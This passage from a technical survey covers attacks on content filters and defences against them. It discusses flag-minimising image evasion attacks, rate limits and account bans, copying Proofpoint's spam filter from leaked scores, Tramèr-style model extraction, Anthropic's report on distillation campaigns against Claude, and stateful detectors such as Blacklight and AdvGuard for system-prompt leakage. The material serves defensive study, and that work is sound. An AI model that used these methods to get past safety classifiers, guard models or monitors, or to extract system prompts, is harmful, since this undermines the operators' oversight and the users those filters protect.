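RayS was the easiest to improve. On ImageNet, a one-by-one search with early stopping reduced its flagged queries from 244 to about 103 but raised its unflagged queries from about 84 to 290. A two-stage search with early stopping made fewer of both than the original, with about 138 flagged and 77 unflagged queries.

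For straight-line distance, the version with the fewest flags combined HopSkipJump with OPT's way of estimating directions. It made 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flagged queries than HopSkipJump but 350 to 1,400 times more unflagged ones. The ImageNet result was at the expensive end, with about 611 flagged queries instead of 953, and about 1.13 million unflagged queries instead of 800. On these figures, the trade pays off only if a flag costs more than about 3,300 ordinary queries:

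| Penalty for a flag, if a query costs 1 | Cost of HopSkipJump | Cost of the low-flag version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 97,000 | 1.2 million |
| 10,000 | 9.5 million | 7.2 million |

Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that their straight-line attacks are probably impractical against real systems, but that the improved RayS is worthwhile whenever being flagged hurts the attacker much more than making another query does.

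They tested this on a commercial filter for sexual images, using 200 ImageNet photographs that another classifier had confidently labelled as unsuitable. The filter rates each image from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as a flag. The original RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to bring the median change down to 32 brightness levels out of 255. The low-flag version needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. These changes are four times as large as those in the ImageNet test. They are visible, but the images remain recognisable. One likely reason for the larger changes is that the service accepts only whole brightness levels, so the attacker can't measure very small improvements.

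The filter's owner charged the same for every query and did not penalize flags, so the researchers used Facebook's penalties instead. In 2023, Meta's published rules for Facebook restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. If each flag counts as a violation, an attacker who abandons each account at the seventh flag needs 12 accounts for the low-flag attack and 25 for the original. An attacker who waits out the one-day restriction and keeps each account until the tenth flag needs 8 accounts for the low-flag attack and 18 for the original.

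### Searches for any ratio of costs

The 2023 attacks mostly assign no cost to unflagged queries. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, adapted label-only attacks to any ratio between the costs of flagged and unflagged queries. They set the cost of an unflagged query to 1 and write c* for the cost of a flagged one.

Their search along a line works like the halving search but divides the interval in the ratio 1 to c*, with the short part at the passing end. When c* is 9, meaning a flagged query costs nine times as much as an unflagged one, the attacker tests a point one-tenth of the way along. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, the chance of a flag is one in ten, so the expected cost of flagged queries equals that of unflagged ones. When c* is 1, this is the ordinary halving search, and as c* grows without limit it becomes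 the one-by-one search. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the halving search cost about 2.5 times as much as this search.

They also found a way to reduce flags in HopSkipJump's direction tests, which Debenedetti and colleagues had thought hard to improve. Before sampling, the attacker moves slightly away from the boundary into the passing region, so that fewer of the random changes cross back and get flagged. To make up for the imbalance, each flagged sample counts for more. If 90% of the samples pass, a flagged one gets nine times the weight of an unflagged one. This weighting has the same effect as subtracting the average answer, which HopSkipJump does to correct for an accidental distance from the boundary.

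The gain depends on the penalty for flagged queries. In one test with a cost ratio of 2 and a budget of 10,000, the changes reduced HopSkipJump's median distance only from 2.24 to 2.13. With a ratio of 1,000 and a budget of 250,000, they reduced it from 23.7 to 12.3. The adapted attacks also beat the low-flag version of HopSkipJump from 2023 when Salmani and colleagues counted only flagged queries, the measure that version was built for. The method for choosing how far to move assumes the boundary is nearly flat around the current image, which may not hold for every network.

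### Rate limits and bans

A rate limit applies to all queries, while a ban for violations depends only on flagged ones. If each account may make r queries a day and the attacker has k accounts, an attack of Q queries takes at least

Q / (rk) days.

A rate limit therefore only delays an attack, and the delay may be short. *HopSkipJumpAttack* mentions that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, 20,000 queries take 11 minutes and Boundary Attack's 1.2 million take 11 hours. With a limit of 100 queries a day, HopSkipJump's 1,752 queries take 17.5 days on one account and less than two days on ten. The 2026 attack's 39 queries are within one account's daily limit, and a limit low enough to prevent that attack from finishing in a day would also restrict many ordinary users.

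Account bans make each flagged query cost the attacker money. If the operator closes an account at its b-th flag, an attack with F flagged queries needs F/b accounts, rounded up. If an account costs $2 and closes at the tenth flag, each flag costs the attacker 20 cents. Waiting between queries doesn't reduce this cost unless old flags expire.

When an operator uses both measures, the number of accounts an attacker needs depends on how long they will wait. Over T days, one account can make rT queries and collect b flags. An attacker who spreads the work evenly therefore needs F/b or Q/(rT) accounts, whichever is larger. The table applies this to HopSkipJump and its low-flag version from 2023, with a limit of 2,400 queries a day and a ban at the tenth flag.

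| Time available | Accounts for HopSkipJump | Accounts for the low-flag version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 96 | 473 |
| 5 days | 96 | 95 |
| 8 days | 96 | 62 |

The ban determines how many accounts HopSkipJump needs, and the rate limit barely affects that number. The low-flag version loses fewer accounts to the ban, but the rate limit makes it too slow for an attacker in a hurry. The two measures work better together than separately, because avoiding one exposes the attacker to the other. The low-flag version of RayS is an exception, since it makes only about 390 queries, 103 of them flagged. It needs 11 accounts and could finish within a day.

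Salmani and colleagues use the same daily limit, which the social network X had published, in an example with a million unflagged queries and 100 flagged ones. They calculate that the attacker would use up 10 accounts on the flagged queries and about 400 on the unflagged ones. The second figure assumes that the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches its daily limit. An attacker who could wait about 42 days could send the same million queries from ten accounts.

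Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from Meta's and X's 2023 rules that an account could make at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones. They were partly guessing, because X said only that it suspended accounts after repeated violations. They also assumed that an attack should take no more than a few days. A more patient attacker could make more unflagged queries from each account, which would raise the ratio. The estimate is based only on how many flags an account collects, so it leaves out stateful detection, in which the operator compares queries with one another and may notice hundreds of nearly identical images even if none is flagged.

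Neither measure can do much against the newest attacks. Even if a filter flagged all 39 queries in the median 2026 attack and accounts were banned at the tenth flag, the attacker would need at most four accounts. The 39-query figure comes from attacks on an undefended ImageNet network, with a somewhat looser limit on image changes than the 8 brightness levels in the 2023 comparison, so attacking a real filter may take more queries.

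Banning accounts at the tenth flag can also catch innocent users over time. Someone who uploads 100 harmless photographs a day to a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would average one flag a day and be banned in about ten days. Letting flags expire protects such users but turns the ban into a rate limit on flagged queries. If an account can safely collect nine flags a month, an attacker with ten accounts can make the low-flag RayS attack's 103 flagged queries in a little over a month without losing an account.

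## Copying the Proofpoint email filter from its scores

The image attacks send all their queries to the live filter, so a rate limit or a ban can interrupt them. An attacker who has a good copy of the filter can search on the copy instead. In 2019, security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers did this to an email filter made by Proofpoint, which sells email security to businesses. They trained their copy on scores that the filter had written into emails.

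### Scores in returned emails

Proofpoint's filter can add a line called X-Proofpoint-Spam-Details to an email's header, which mail programs normally hide. The line contains scores from the filter's spam engine, and customers use them to see how the filter rated a message. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how outsiders could get these scores. When someone writes to an address that doesn't exist, the customer's own mail server, which sits behind the filter, may return the message to the sender with the header and its scores still attached.

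Pearce and Landers sent a large number of emails through the system and collected the scores, according to MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reposts a newer version of the ATLAS entry, they picked one score, mlxlogscore, because it rose and fell with several others in the header. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer emails. They trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, ignoring word order.

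They then searched the copy for the words that most raised or lowered the score, and used them to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter. Lowd and Meek's spammers had looked for similar lists of words, but using only labels. Pearce and Landers (2019) released the code from their talk at the security conference DerbyCon as *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*.

In March 2020, the leak entered the US government's public database of software flaws. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* describes emails that receive better scores "with a goal of delivering malicious emails", but it doesn't say that the emails got through. Proofpoint replied that mlxlogscore is an interim value that the product doesn't use directly to block spam, and that the engine behind it isn't used to block viruses or malware. It also said that most customers run a second engine, which updates its scoring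 in real time and separately for each recipient. MITRE counts the better scores as a bypass. The scores are good evidence that the copy had captured how one component worked, but they don't show how many of the emails would have reached an inbox.

In its advisory, Proofpoint recommends that customers turn on recipient verification, which stops emails to nonexistent addresses before they reach the server that would return them. Customers can also set the filter to leave out the header line, which Proofpoint says doesn't make the filter less effective. Proofpoint announces no change to the filter itself in the advisory, and rates the flaw's severity at 3.7 out of 10.

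Both are ordinary changes to a mail system's settings. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should ask whether an attack on a model depends on a more general security problem, such as a data leak, that existing tools can fix. The Proofpoint attack depended on such a leak. Fixing it doesn't take back the scores that people have already collected, but those scores become less useful as the filter changes.

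### Three queries for two features

Pearce and Landers had to train their copy. With a simpler filter and exact scores, the attacker can calculate it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how to do this for logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β)),

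where x₁ to x_d are the input's d features, w₁ to w_d are their weights and β is a constant. An attacker who sees p can undo the conversion:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β.

The attacker can calculate the left side from the score and already knows the features because they chose the input. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and β. With d + 1 queries the attacker can solve for all of them, as long as no equation follows from the others, as one would if the attacker sent the same email twice.

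Suppose a filter counts links (x₁) and office words (x₂) per hundred words of an email, and flags any email with a score above 0.5. Its weights are 1.2 for links and −0.4 for office words, and β is −2. The attacker doesn't know these numbers and sends three emails:

| Links | Office words | Score p | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1192 | −2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3100 | −0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0832 | −2.4 |

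The first row gives β = −2. Each added link raises the last column by 1.2 and each added office word lowers it by 0.4, so the attacker has both weights. They can then work out on paper that a spam email with 5 links needs 10 office words to pass, since 1.2 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 0, which corresponds to a score of 0.5.

The attacker copied the filter exactly using three emails, none of which was flagged. A halving search gets about half its queries flagged, but scores from harmless emails are just as useful to an attacker, so counting flags does little to stop this kind of copying.

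Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on logistic regressions they had trained on public data. Copying a model took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every test input. They also attacked models that they had trained through Amazon's machine-learning service and could access only by sending queries. Copying one of these, which recognised handwritten digits, took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost 7 cents.

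These models had at most about a hundred features. The Hotmail filters that Lowd and Meek attacked had almost 290,000, so copying one exactly would take almost 290,000 queries, even with perfect scores. That is many more than the median attack needed to evade the filter using common words. But an attacker can make a rougher copy with fewer queries. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model with 412,160 unknown parameters using a tenth as many equations as parameters, and the copy's probabilities were off by about one part in a thousand.

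### Rounding or hiding the scores

Operators can make copying harder by returning less precise scores. If the filter in the example rounds to two decimal places, the three scores become 0.12, 0.31 and 0.08. The attacker's equations then give a weight of about 1.19 for links and −0.45 for office words. This copy passes the spam with 5 links and 9 office words, but the real filter still flags it. If the filter rounds to one decimal place, the first and third emails both score 0.1, so office words appear to have no effect.

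The attacker can recover most of the lost precision by choosing better emails. Rounding causes the largest errors when two emails have similar scores, or when the scores are close to 0 or 1, where a small change in p makes a large difference to ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the attacker sends two more emails with 1.5 links each. The one with no office words has a rounded score of 0.45, and the one with 4 office words has a rounded score of 0.14. From these scores and the first email's, the attacker can calculate both weights and β to within 1%.

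If the filter returns only labels, the attacker has to find two points on the boundary, which is a straight line in this example. They can run a binary search between 0 and 10 links with no office words, then repeat it with 5 office words. The first search finds the boundary at about 1.67 links and the second at about 3.33. These points give the weights only relative to each other, but that is enough to work out which emails will pass.

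| What the filter returns | Queries | Flagged queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact score | 3 | 0 |
| Score rounded to two decimals | 5 | 0 |
| Label only, ten halvings per search | 24 | 13 |

Hiding the scores therefore has two benefits for the operator. The attacker needs more queries, and many of them now count towards a ban.

Tramèr and colleagues found a larger difference with more features. They compared their equation-solving attacks with several label-only methods, including Lowd and Meek's. These are the average numbers of queries:

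| Model | With scores | With labels only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 2,050 |
| Logistic regression, more than two classes | 260 | 26,000 |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 |

The label-only copy of the neural network agreed with the original on about 99% of test inputs, compared with over 99.9% for the copy made from scores. For two-class models, reaching 99% agreement took only 827 label-only queries. The attacker trained a rough copy on random queries, queried the original on inputs where the copy's predictions were least certain, and trained again.

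Rounding the scores helped much less than removing them. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack on logistic regressions with more than two classes. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than the label-only attack. Rounding worked better for some decision trees, which sort inputs into groups by a series of questions and give each group its own confidence score. Tramèr and colleagues used the score to recognise which group an input had landed in, so they couldn't tell groups apart when rounding gave them the same score.

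The query limit determines whether a fiftyfold increase in queries matters. At Amazon's price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, 2,050 queries cost about 20 cents, but with a limit of 100 queries a day, they take three weeks on one account. The 41-query attack finishes on the first day.

### Searching on the copy

An attacker needs to build the copy only once. Attacking ten images on the live filter with HopSkipJump would take about 17,500 queries, more than half of them flagged. With a copy, the attacker can run the same search without querying the live filter or being flagged, then send it only the ten results. Copying can take far more queries than a single evasion, as it does for some convex classifiers, so it suits attackers who want to evade the same filter many times.

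Rate limits and bans still apply while the attacker is collecting data for the copy. Eykholt and colleagues argue that this reconnaissance looks clearly different from ordinary use and that defenders should take advantage of that difference. In the Proofpoint case, the obvious sign would have been a stream of emails to addresses that didn't exist. Once the attacker has enough data, the operator sees nothing until the finished emails arrive. MITRE notes that even the final check on the live system may be hard to detect, because it takes so few queries.

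If an operator uses a guard model with public weights, such as Meta's Llama Guard, an attacker who finds out or guesses which model it is can download it instead of querying the service to build a copy. The attacker can then see the guard's scores even if the service hides them. If the operator has trained the guard further on private data, the public version will match it less closely, but may still be close enough to be useful.

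### Why an attack can fail on the original

A copy can agree with the original on almost every input and still be wrong about most of the inputs the attacker finds, because a search for messages that pass the copy also turns up the copy's own mistakes. Suppose an attacker tries 10,000 variants of a message on the copy, and the original would pass only 20 of them. The copy passes 18 of those 20 but also wrongly passes 100 others. The two filters agree on 99% of the variants, yet only 18 of the 118 that pass the copy, or 15%, would pass the original.

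Even so, this copy would save the attacker many queries. An attacker who tests the 118 variants on the live filter in random order needs about six queries on average to find one that passes. Without the copy, the attacker would test the 10,000 variants at random and need about 480. Nearly all the failed attempts would be flagged, so the copy also reduces the number of flags from about 475 to about five.

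A rough copy of a model can be good enough for designing attacks on the original. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Nicolas Papernot and others on neural networks, in which attacks made using copies with about 80% accuracy were very likely to work on the originals. MITRE also records that researchers at Berkeley copied commercial translation services and used the copies to find inputs that made the live Google and Systran translators change chosen words or drop whole sentences.

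A copy also becomes outdated. Proofpoint says it updates its spam rules every five minutes, although a new rule doesn't necessarily change how the filter treats most words. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) gives frequent retuning as a reason for attackers not to aim for a perfect copy, since the original may have changed by the time they finish. A rough copy finished the same day may be more useful to them.

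Finally, the attacker may have copied only part of the system. An email that scores well on a copy of Proofpoint's older engine may fail on the newer one. Because the newer engine scores emails separately for each recipient, scores collected from one address may be poor predictors of scores at another.

### Distillation campaigns against Claude

Copying a language model's abilities takes far more queries than copying an email filter. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said they were copying abilities such as writing code and using software tools. The technique, called distillation, means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and developers routinely use it on their own models.

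| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating computers, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

The total comes to nearly 700 exchanges per account, or about 23 a day over a month, which no ordinary rate limit would prevent. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers used services that resell access. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

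Anthropic looked for patterns across requests and accounts, such as thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their traffic at coordinated times. A filter that judged each request separately would have had little to flag, because a typical request looked like an ordinary instruction to analyse data carefully. To identify who was behind each campaign, Anthropic used IP addresses and other request metadata, and in some cases information from other companies that had seen the same activity.

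Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic has since built classifiers that look for distillation patterns, and has tightened identity checks for educational, research and start-up accounts, which the campaigns had exploited most often. Anthropic competes with MiniMax, and outsiders can't check most of the account data behind its accusations.

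With that many accounts, even blind guessing could get past a very good filter. If the filter misses 0.01% of independent attempts and the operator closes each account at its first flag, an attacker with 24,000 accounts has about a 91% chance of at least one success. To prevent this, the operator would have to recognise that the accounts belong to the same attacker and close them before most have been used.

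## Blacklight and the detection of attacks across many queries

Queries from one attacker often look alike, even when they come from many accounts. Attacks such as HopSkipJump test many slightly different versions of one image at every step, while ordinary users rarely send a thousand near-copies of a photograph. Operators who use stateful detection store earlier queries and look for such runs, even among queries that the filter passed. This removes much of the advantage of the low-flag image attacks, whose many extra queries closely resemble one another.

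### Comparing queries within one account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed what they believe was the first detector of this kind for evasion attacks. It stores each account's recent queries and computes, for every new image x,

D(x) = (1/50) Σ ‖E(x) − E(xⱼ)‖,

where x₁ to x₅₀ are the 50 most similar images that the account has already sent, and E is a neural network that turns an image into 256 numbers. If D(x) falls below a threshold, the operator bans the account.

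Chen and colleagues trained E on pairs of images to give similar numbers to a photograph and a shifted, rotated or brightened version of it, and different numbers to two different photographs. Comparing the pixels directly would be simpler, but the operator would have to store a full copy of every image, and shifting a picture slightly changes a large share of its pixel values.

They tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, and set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would cause a false alarm if one user sent them all in random order. Boundary Attack needed about 14,700 queries to force a chosen wrong label and set off the detector 288 times. NES, an attack that estimates directions by averaging many answers, needed about 325,000 queries and set it off 6,377 times. Both attacks averaged one alarm per 51 queries, which is the maximum rate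 because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears its history after each alarm.

Attackers who disguised their queries did better. The most effective disguise succeeded in 76% of trials and set off 97 alarms on average. A detector that compared pixels would have raised only 12 alarms against the same attack, so the trained network forced the attacker to use about eight times as many accounts.

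This detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can raise an alarm. That mattered little in 2019, when attacks took thousands of queries, but the label-only attack from 2026 takes a median of 39 on ImageNet and would usually finish before the first alarm.

### How Blacklight works

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assume that attackers can always get more accounts. Their detector, also called Blacklight, compares each query with recent queries from all users, and it rejects near-copies instead of banning anyone. The difficulty is speed. Comparing one ImageNet photograph with a million others took 23 minutes on their server, so Blacklight reduces each image to a short fingerprint:

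1. It quantizes the image, replacing each brightness value from 0 to 255 with one of a few levels 50 apart. Most tiny changes disappear at this step.
2. It lays all the values out in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for ImageNet. These segments overlap, so a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values has 3,053 of them.
3. It adds a secret random value to each segment and hashes the result. A hash function turns data into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same data, and nobody can feasibly work back from the number to the data.
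4. It keeps the 50 largest hashes as the fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any one earlier query, it rejects the new query.

Suppose a row has eight values: 12, 64, 71, 130, 128, 203, 55 and 90. Rounded down, their levels are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 1 and 1. An attacker changes the values slightly, to 14, 62, 73, 127, 131, 201, 53 and 93. The levels stay the same, so the hashes do too. If the attacker instead lowers 203 to 199, that value drops to level 3. With segments of three values, the row has six segments, and the change alters the three that contain that value. In a CIFAR-10 image, one such change alters at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes, which on average removes less than one of the 50 in the fingerprint.

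Choosing the largest hashes gives the same image the same fingerprint every time, but an attacker who doesn't know the secret value can't predict which segments the fingerprint will include. If two images share 90% of their segments, roughly 45 of their 50 hashes should match, whereas unrelated photographs share very few.

At 32 bytes per hash, a fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes, so a million take about 1.6 gigabytes. Looking up a new query among 100,000 stored fingerprints takes a few milliseconds, and this time hardly grows as more are stored. The operator empties the store periodically, for example once a day, and picks a new secret value.

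### What Blacklight caught

Li and colleagues ran five attacks on four tasks: recognising handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 images and ImageNet photographs. Each attack had up to 100,000 queries to force a chosen wrong label. These are the ImageNet results, including those for ECO, another score-based search:

| Attack | Feedback | Median queries with no defence | Queries before detection | Share of queries caught |
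| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECO | Scores | 3,066 | 2 | 99.9% |
| NES | Scores | 10,213 | 3 | 97.6% |
| NES | Labels | over 100,000 | 6 | 95.2% |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 12,625 | 7 | 98.3% |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 69,509 | 48 | 94.9% |

Blacklight detected every attack on all four tasks. When it rejected the queries it caught, no attack succeeded within the limit. Boundary Attack was the hardest to catch, and Blacklight recognised only 62% to 69% of that attack's queries on the three tasks with smaller images. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images caused false alarms, but this was an easy test because the test images were mostly unrelated to one another.

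On CIFAR-10, the 2019 detector caught only 1% to 2% of the queries in the same attacks, and attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. The share is low because the detector's design allows at most one query in 51 to trigger an alarm. Chen and colleagues intended the attacker to lose an account with each alarm, so this comparison shows a weakness in their detector only if accounts are almost free.

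Li and colleagues also simulated much faster attacks by keeping only a fraction of the queries from recorded attacks. With 50 queries left, Blacklight detected at least 89% of attacks of each type. With ten left, it detected all the ECO attacks but only 31% of the label-only NES attacks. Detecting an attack takes only one match, so these figures don't show how many of the shortened attacks Blacklight would have stopped.

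### Attacks that learn from rejections

A detector that rejects near-copies is a classifier with its own decision boundary. An attacker learns from each rejection that a query was too similar to an earlier one, and from each acceptance that it was different enough. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, adapted six existing attacks to use this information. They tested the adapted attacks on the 2019 detector, on Blacklight and on two others. One of those two, PIHA, also matches image fingerprints across all users.

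Without adaptation, none of the six attacks succeeded against Blacklight. The adapted versions succeeded on 81% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images and 38% to 100% of ImageNet photographs, depending on the attack. The best label-only attack on ImageNet succeeded on 93% of the photographs and took about 1,000 queries on average when it succeeded.

Blacklight did make the attacks longer. On CIFAR-10, NES needed about 900 queries without a defence and about 1,500 with Blacklight. But commercial image services charge $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so Feng and colleagues estimated that the extra queries would add less than $1 to the cost of an attack like this and about $18 to the most expensive one.

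An attacker could get past the 2019 detector without adapting the attack, by switching to a new account after each ban. This took between 2 and 21 accounts per image, or $4 to $42 at $2 an account.

Making Blacklight stricter helped little. When Feng and colleagues set it to reject less similar queries too, false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of about a million ordinary images, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Against Blacklight and PIHA together, the attacks succeeded 63% to 95% of the time. Some trade-off between catching attacks and sparing honest users is unavoidable. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of similarity measures.

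### Sequences instead of pairs

Blacklight looks for the closest match to each query, so an attacker can evade it by keeping every pair of queries far enough apart. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, analyze the whole sequence of queries. Their detector links each new query to the most similar earlier one. The queries in an attack form a tree, in which a cluster of test queries around one image leads to the next image and another cluster around it. Benign queries form small, scattered groups. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high total similarity, and a neural network then analyzes the pattern of links.

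Attacks adapted with Feng and colleagues' method succeeded 4% of the time against this detector, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. The detector raised false alarms on 0.04% of queries. However, the adapted attacks use feedback about whether single queries are too similar, and an attacker who tried to change the shape of the tree might do better.

Honest users who send near-duplicates are a separate problem. A security camera, for example, produces thousands of almost identical pictures. Blacklight also compares all users' queries, so two strangers' uploads of the same popular picture will match. For exact repeats, the operator could return the earlier verdict, which gives an attacker no new information, but pictures that differ slightly are harder to handle.

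*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the classifier's scores to tell cameras from attackers. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the score for the original class tends to drift over time. In the paper's camera pictures, the scores varied without such a trend. The detector collects at least 15 similar queries, then tests whether each score is correlated with the ones before it. This works even if users see only labels, because the operator always has the scores.

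They tried it on 100 attack sequences and 100 camera sequences of 50 images each. With the ImageNet classifier, the detectors raised these numbers of alarms:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Camera sequences wrongly caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blacklight, standard settings | 100 | 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 41 | 0 |
| Similarity and scores | 100 | 0 |

A camera scene that changes gradually, such as a street at dusk, might still produce drifting scores and a false alarm. The extra check also takes time. When the attack queries were mixed with thousands of ordinary ones, detection on ImageNet took up to 45 queries on average, again too slow to stop a 39-query attack.

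Lee and colleagues also ran adapted versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack against the similarity check alone, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their versions also failed completely against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had succeeded on 82% and 98% of images with the same two attacks. Lee and colleagues also didn't test the adapted attacks that had done best against Blacklight on ImageNet.

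### Prompts instead of images

Choosing a similarity measure is harder for text because two messages can mean the same thing without sharing any words. Blacklight can process text after converting it into numbers that represent its meaning. In a small trial by Feng and colleagues on 100 film reviews, this cut the success rate of a synonym-swapping attack from 100% to zero. An adapted attack then succeeded on 78% of the reviews but had to change a fifth of the words on average, which may have damaged the text more than a real attacker could accept.

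Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to chatbots in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. Developers give a chatbot hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and attackers try to make it reveal them, sometimes through a long series of reworded questions that each look harmless. The paper's detector, AdvGuard, links each question to the most similar earlier one in the same session and examines the resulting groups much as *Query Provenance Analysis* does. It examines a group only once it contains at least 30 questions. Until then, a separate classifier judges each question by itself.

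When the researchers mixed four kinds of attack into ordinary questions, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attack questions and wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of the ordinary ones. On the attack where the difference was largest, AdvGuard caught at least 94%, while two existing filters that judge each prompt separately caught about 35% and 71%. Some of that difference may come from training, because AdvGuard's single-question classifier was trained on examples of prompt leakage, while the researchers used the other filters as released.

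A false alarm rate of 3.4% is high for a system that can block the rest of a session. Nayan and colleagues recognise that honest users who repeatedly revise text or code also produce large groups of similar requests. The ordinary conversations in their tests averaged between 4 and 12 turns, so the tests probably included few long editing sessions.

AdvGuard also doesn't connect queries from different accounts. To catch an attack spread over many accounts, an operator would have to compare their sessions, as Anthropic did when it traced the distillation campaigns.

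### How long to keep queries

Any stateful detector eventually deletes old queries, and a patient attacker can wait for that. Chen and colleagues estimated the delay for an attacker who uses one account and avoids detection throughout. If the operator keeps queries for 100 hours, an attack that would otherwise set off 97 alarms takes 9,700 hours, or about 13 months. Storing 100 hours of queries from a user who constantly sends 1,800 a minute requires 5.5 gigabytes, which they priced at 14 cents a month.

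If the operator stores only a fixed number of recent queries, an attacker can pay to clear them instead of waiting. When the limit is 10,000 queries per account, for example, the attacker can send 10,000 unrelated images to push the old ones out. Doing this 97 times costs about $1,500, compared with about $20 for the attack when there is no defence.

Li, Shan and colleagues simulated attackers who stopped at each rejection and continued after Blacklight's next daily reset. Switching accounts doesn't shorten the wait, because Blacklight keeps one store for all accounts. The fastest attack on CIFAR-10 took 1,092 days, at roughly one query a day. A 39-query attack at the same pace would take less than six weeks, and the attacks that learn from rejections don't have to wait at all.

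### Rejecting a query or banning an account

An honest user who triggers a false alarm loses one answer if the operator rejects the query, but loses the whole account if the operator bans users at the first alarm.

Rejecting detected queries works only if the detector recognises nearly all of an attack's queries, because the attacker can still use every answer that gets through. Banning accounts can work even if the detector catches only one query in 51, as long as accounts are expensive enough.

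Rejecting queries also reveals more about the detector than banning accounts does. If the detector only rejects queries, an attacker can keep sending them and learn something from each verdict for the price of a normal query. A ban gives the attacker one piece of information and ends the account. Chen and colleagues calculate that even a well-planned test of their detector yields only about 5.6 bits of information per account.

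The operator can make each ban even less informative by delaying it. If the operator closes a flagged account only when its total number of queries reaches a power of two, such as 64 or 128, the attacker can't tell which query caused the alarm. Each ban then reveals at most 4.4 bits, but the attacker may get up to twice as many queries from each account.

Each of the four detectors that Feng and colleagues attacked either rejects queries or bans accounts. An operator could do both, rejecting each near-duplicate query and closing an account after a few dozen rejections. Honest users would rarely reach that number unless they send near-duplicates. An attacker who learns from rejections would have to pay for new accounts as well as queries.

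## Random noise in a classifier's answers

Stateful detection requires the operator to store past queries and compare them. Another defence, which doesn't require stored queries, is to make every answer slightly random. An attacker who compares two answers then can't tell whether the difference comes from their change to the input or from chance.

### Noise against step size

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed a simple version. The operator adds a small random amount to every value of the input before classifying it, and draws new amounts for each query. A score-based attacker who wants to know whether a step helps then measures

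h = f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂),

where f is the classifier's lead for its current verdict, u the attacker's direction, μ the size of the step, v₁ and v₂ the operator's random draws, and ν the size of the noise. The attack goes wrong when the noise changes the sign of h, because the attacker then keeps a bad step or discards a good one.

Suppose a step lowers f by 0.01, and the noise in each answer is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. Comparing one answer from before the step with one from after it then gives the wrong sign 44% of the time. If the attacker takes a step ten times as long and f falls ten times as far, the error rate drops to 8%. Averaging 100 answers at each point also reduces the short step's error rate to 8%, but takes 200 queries instead of two.

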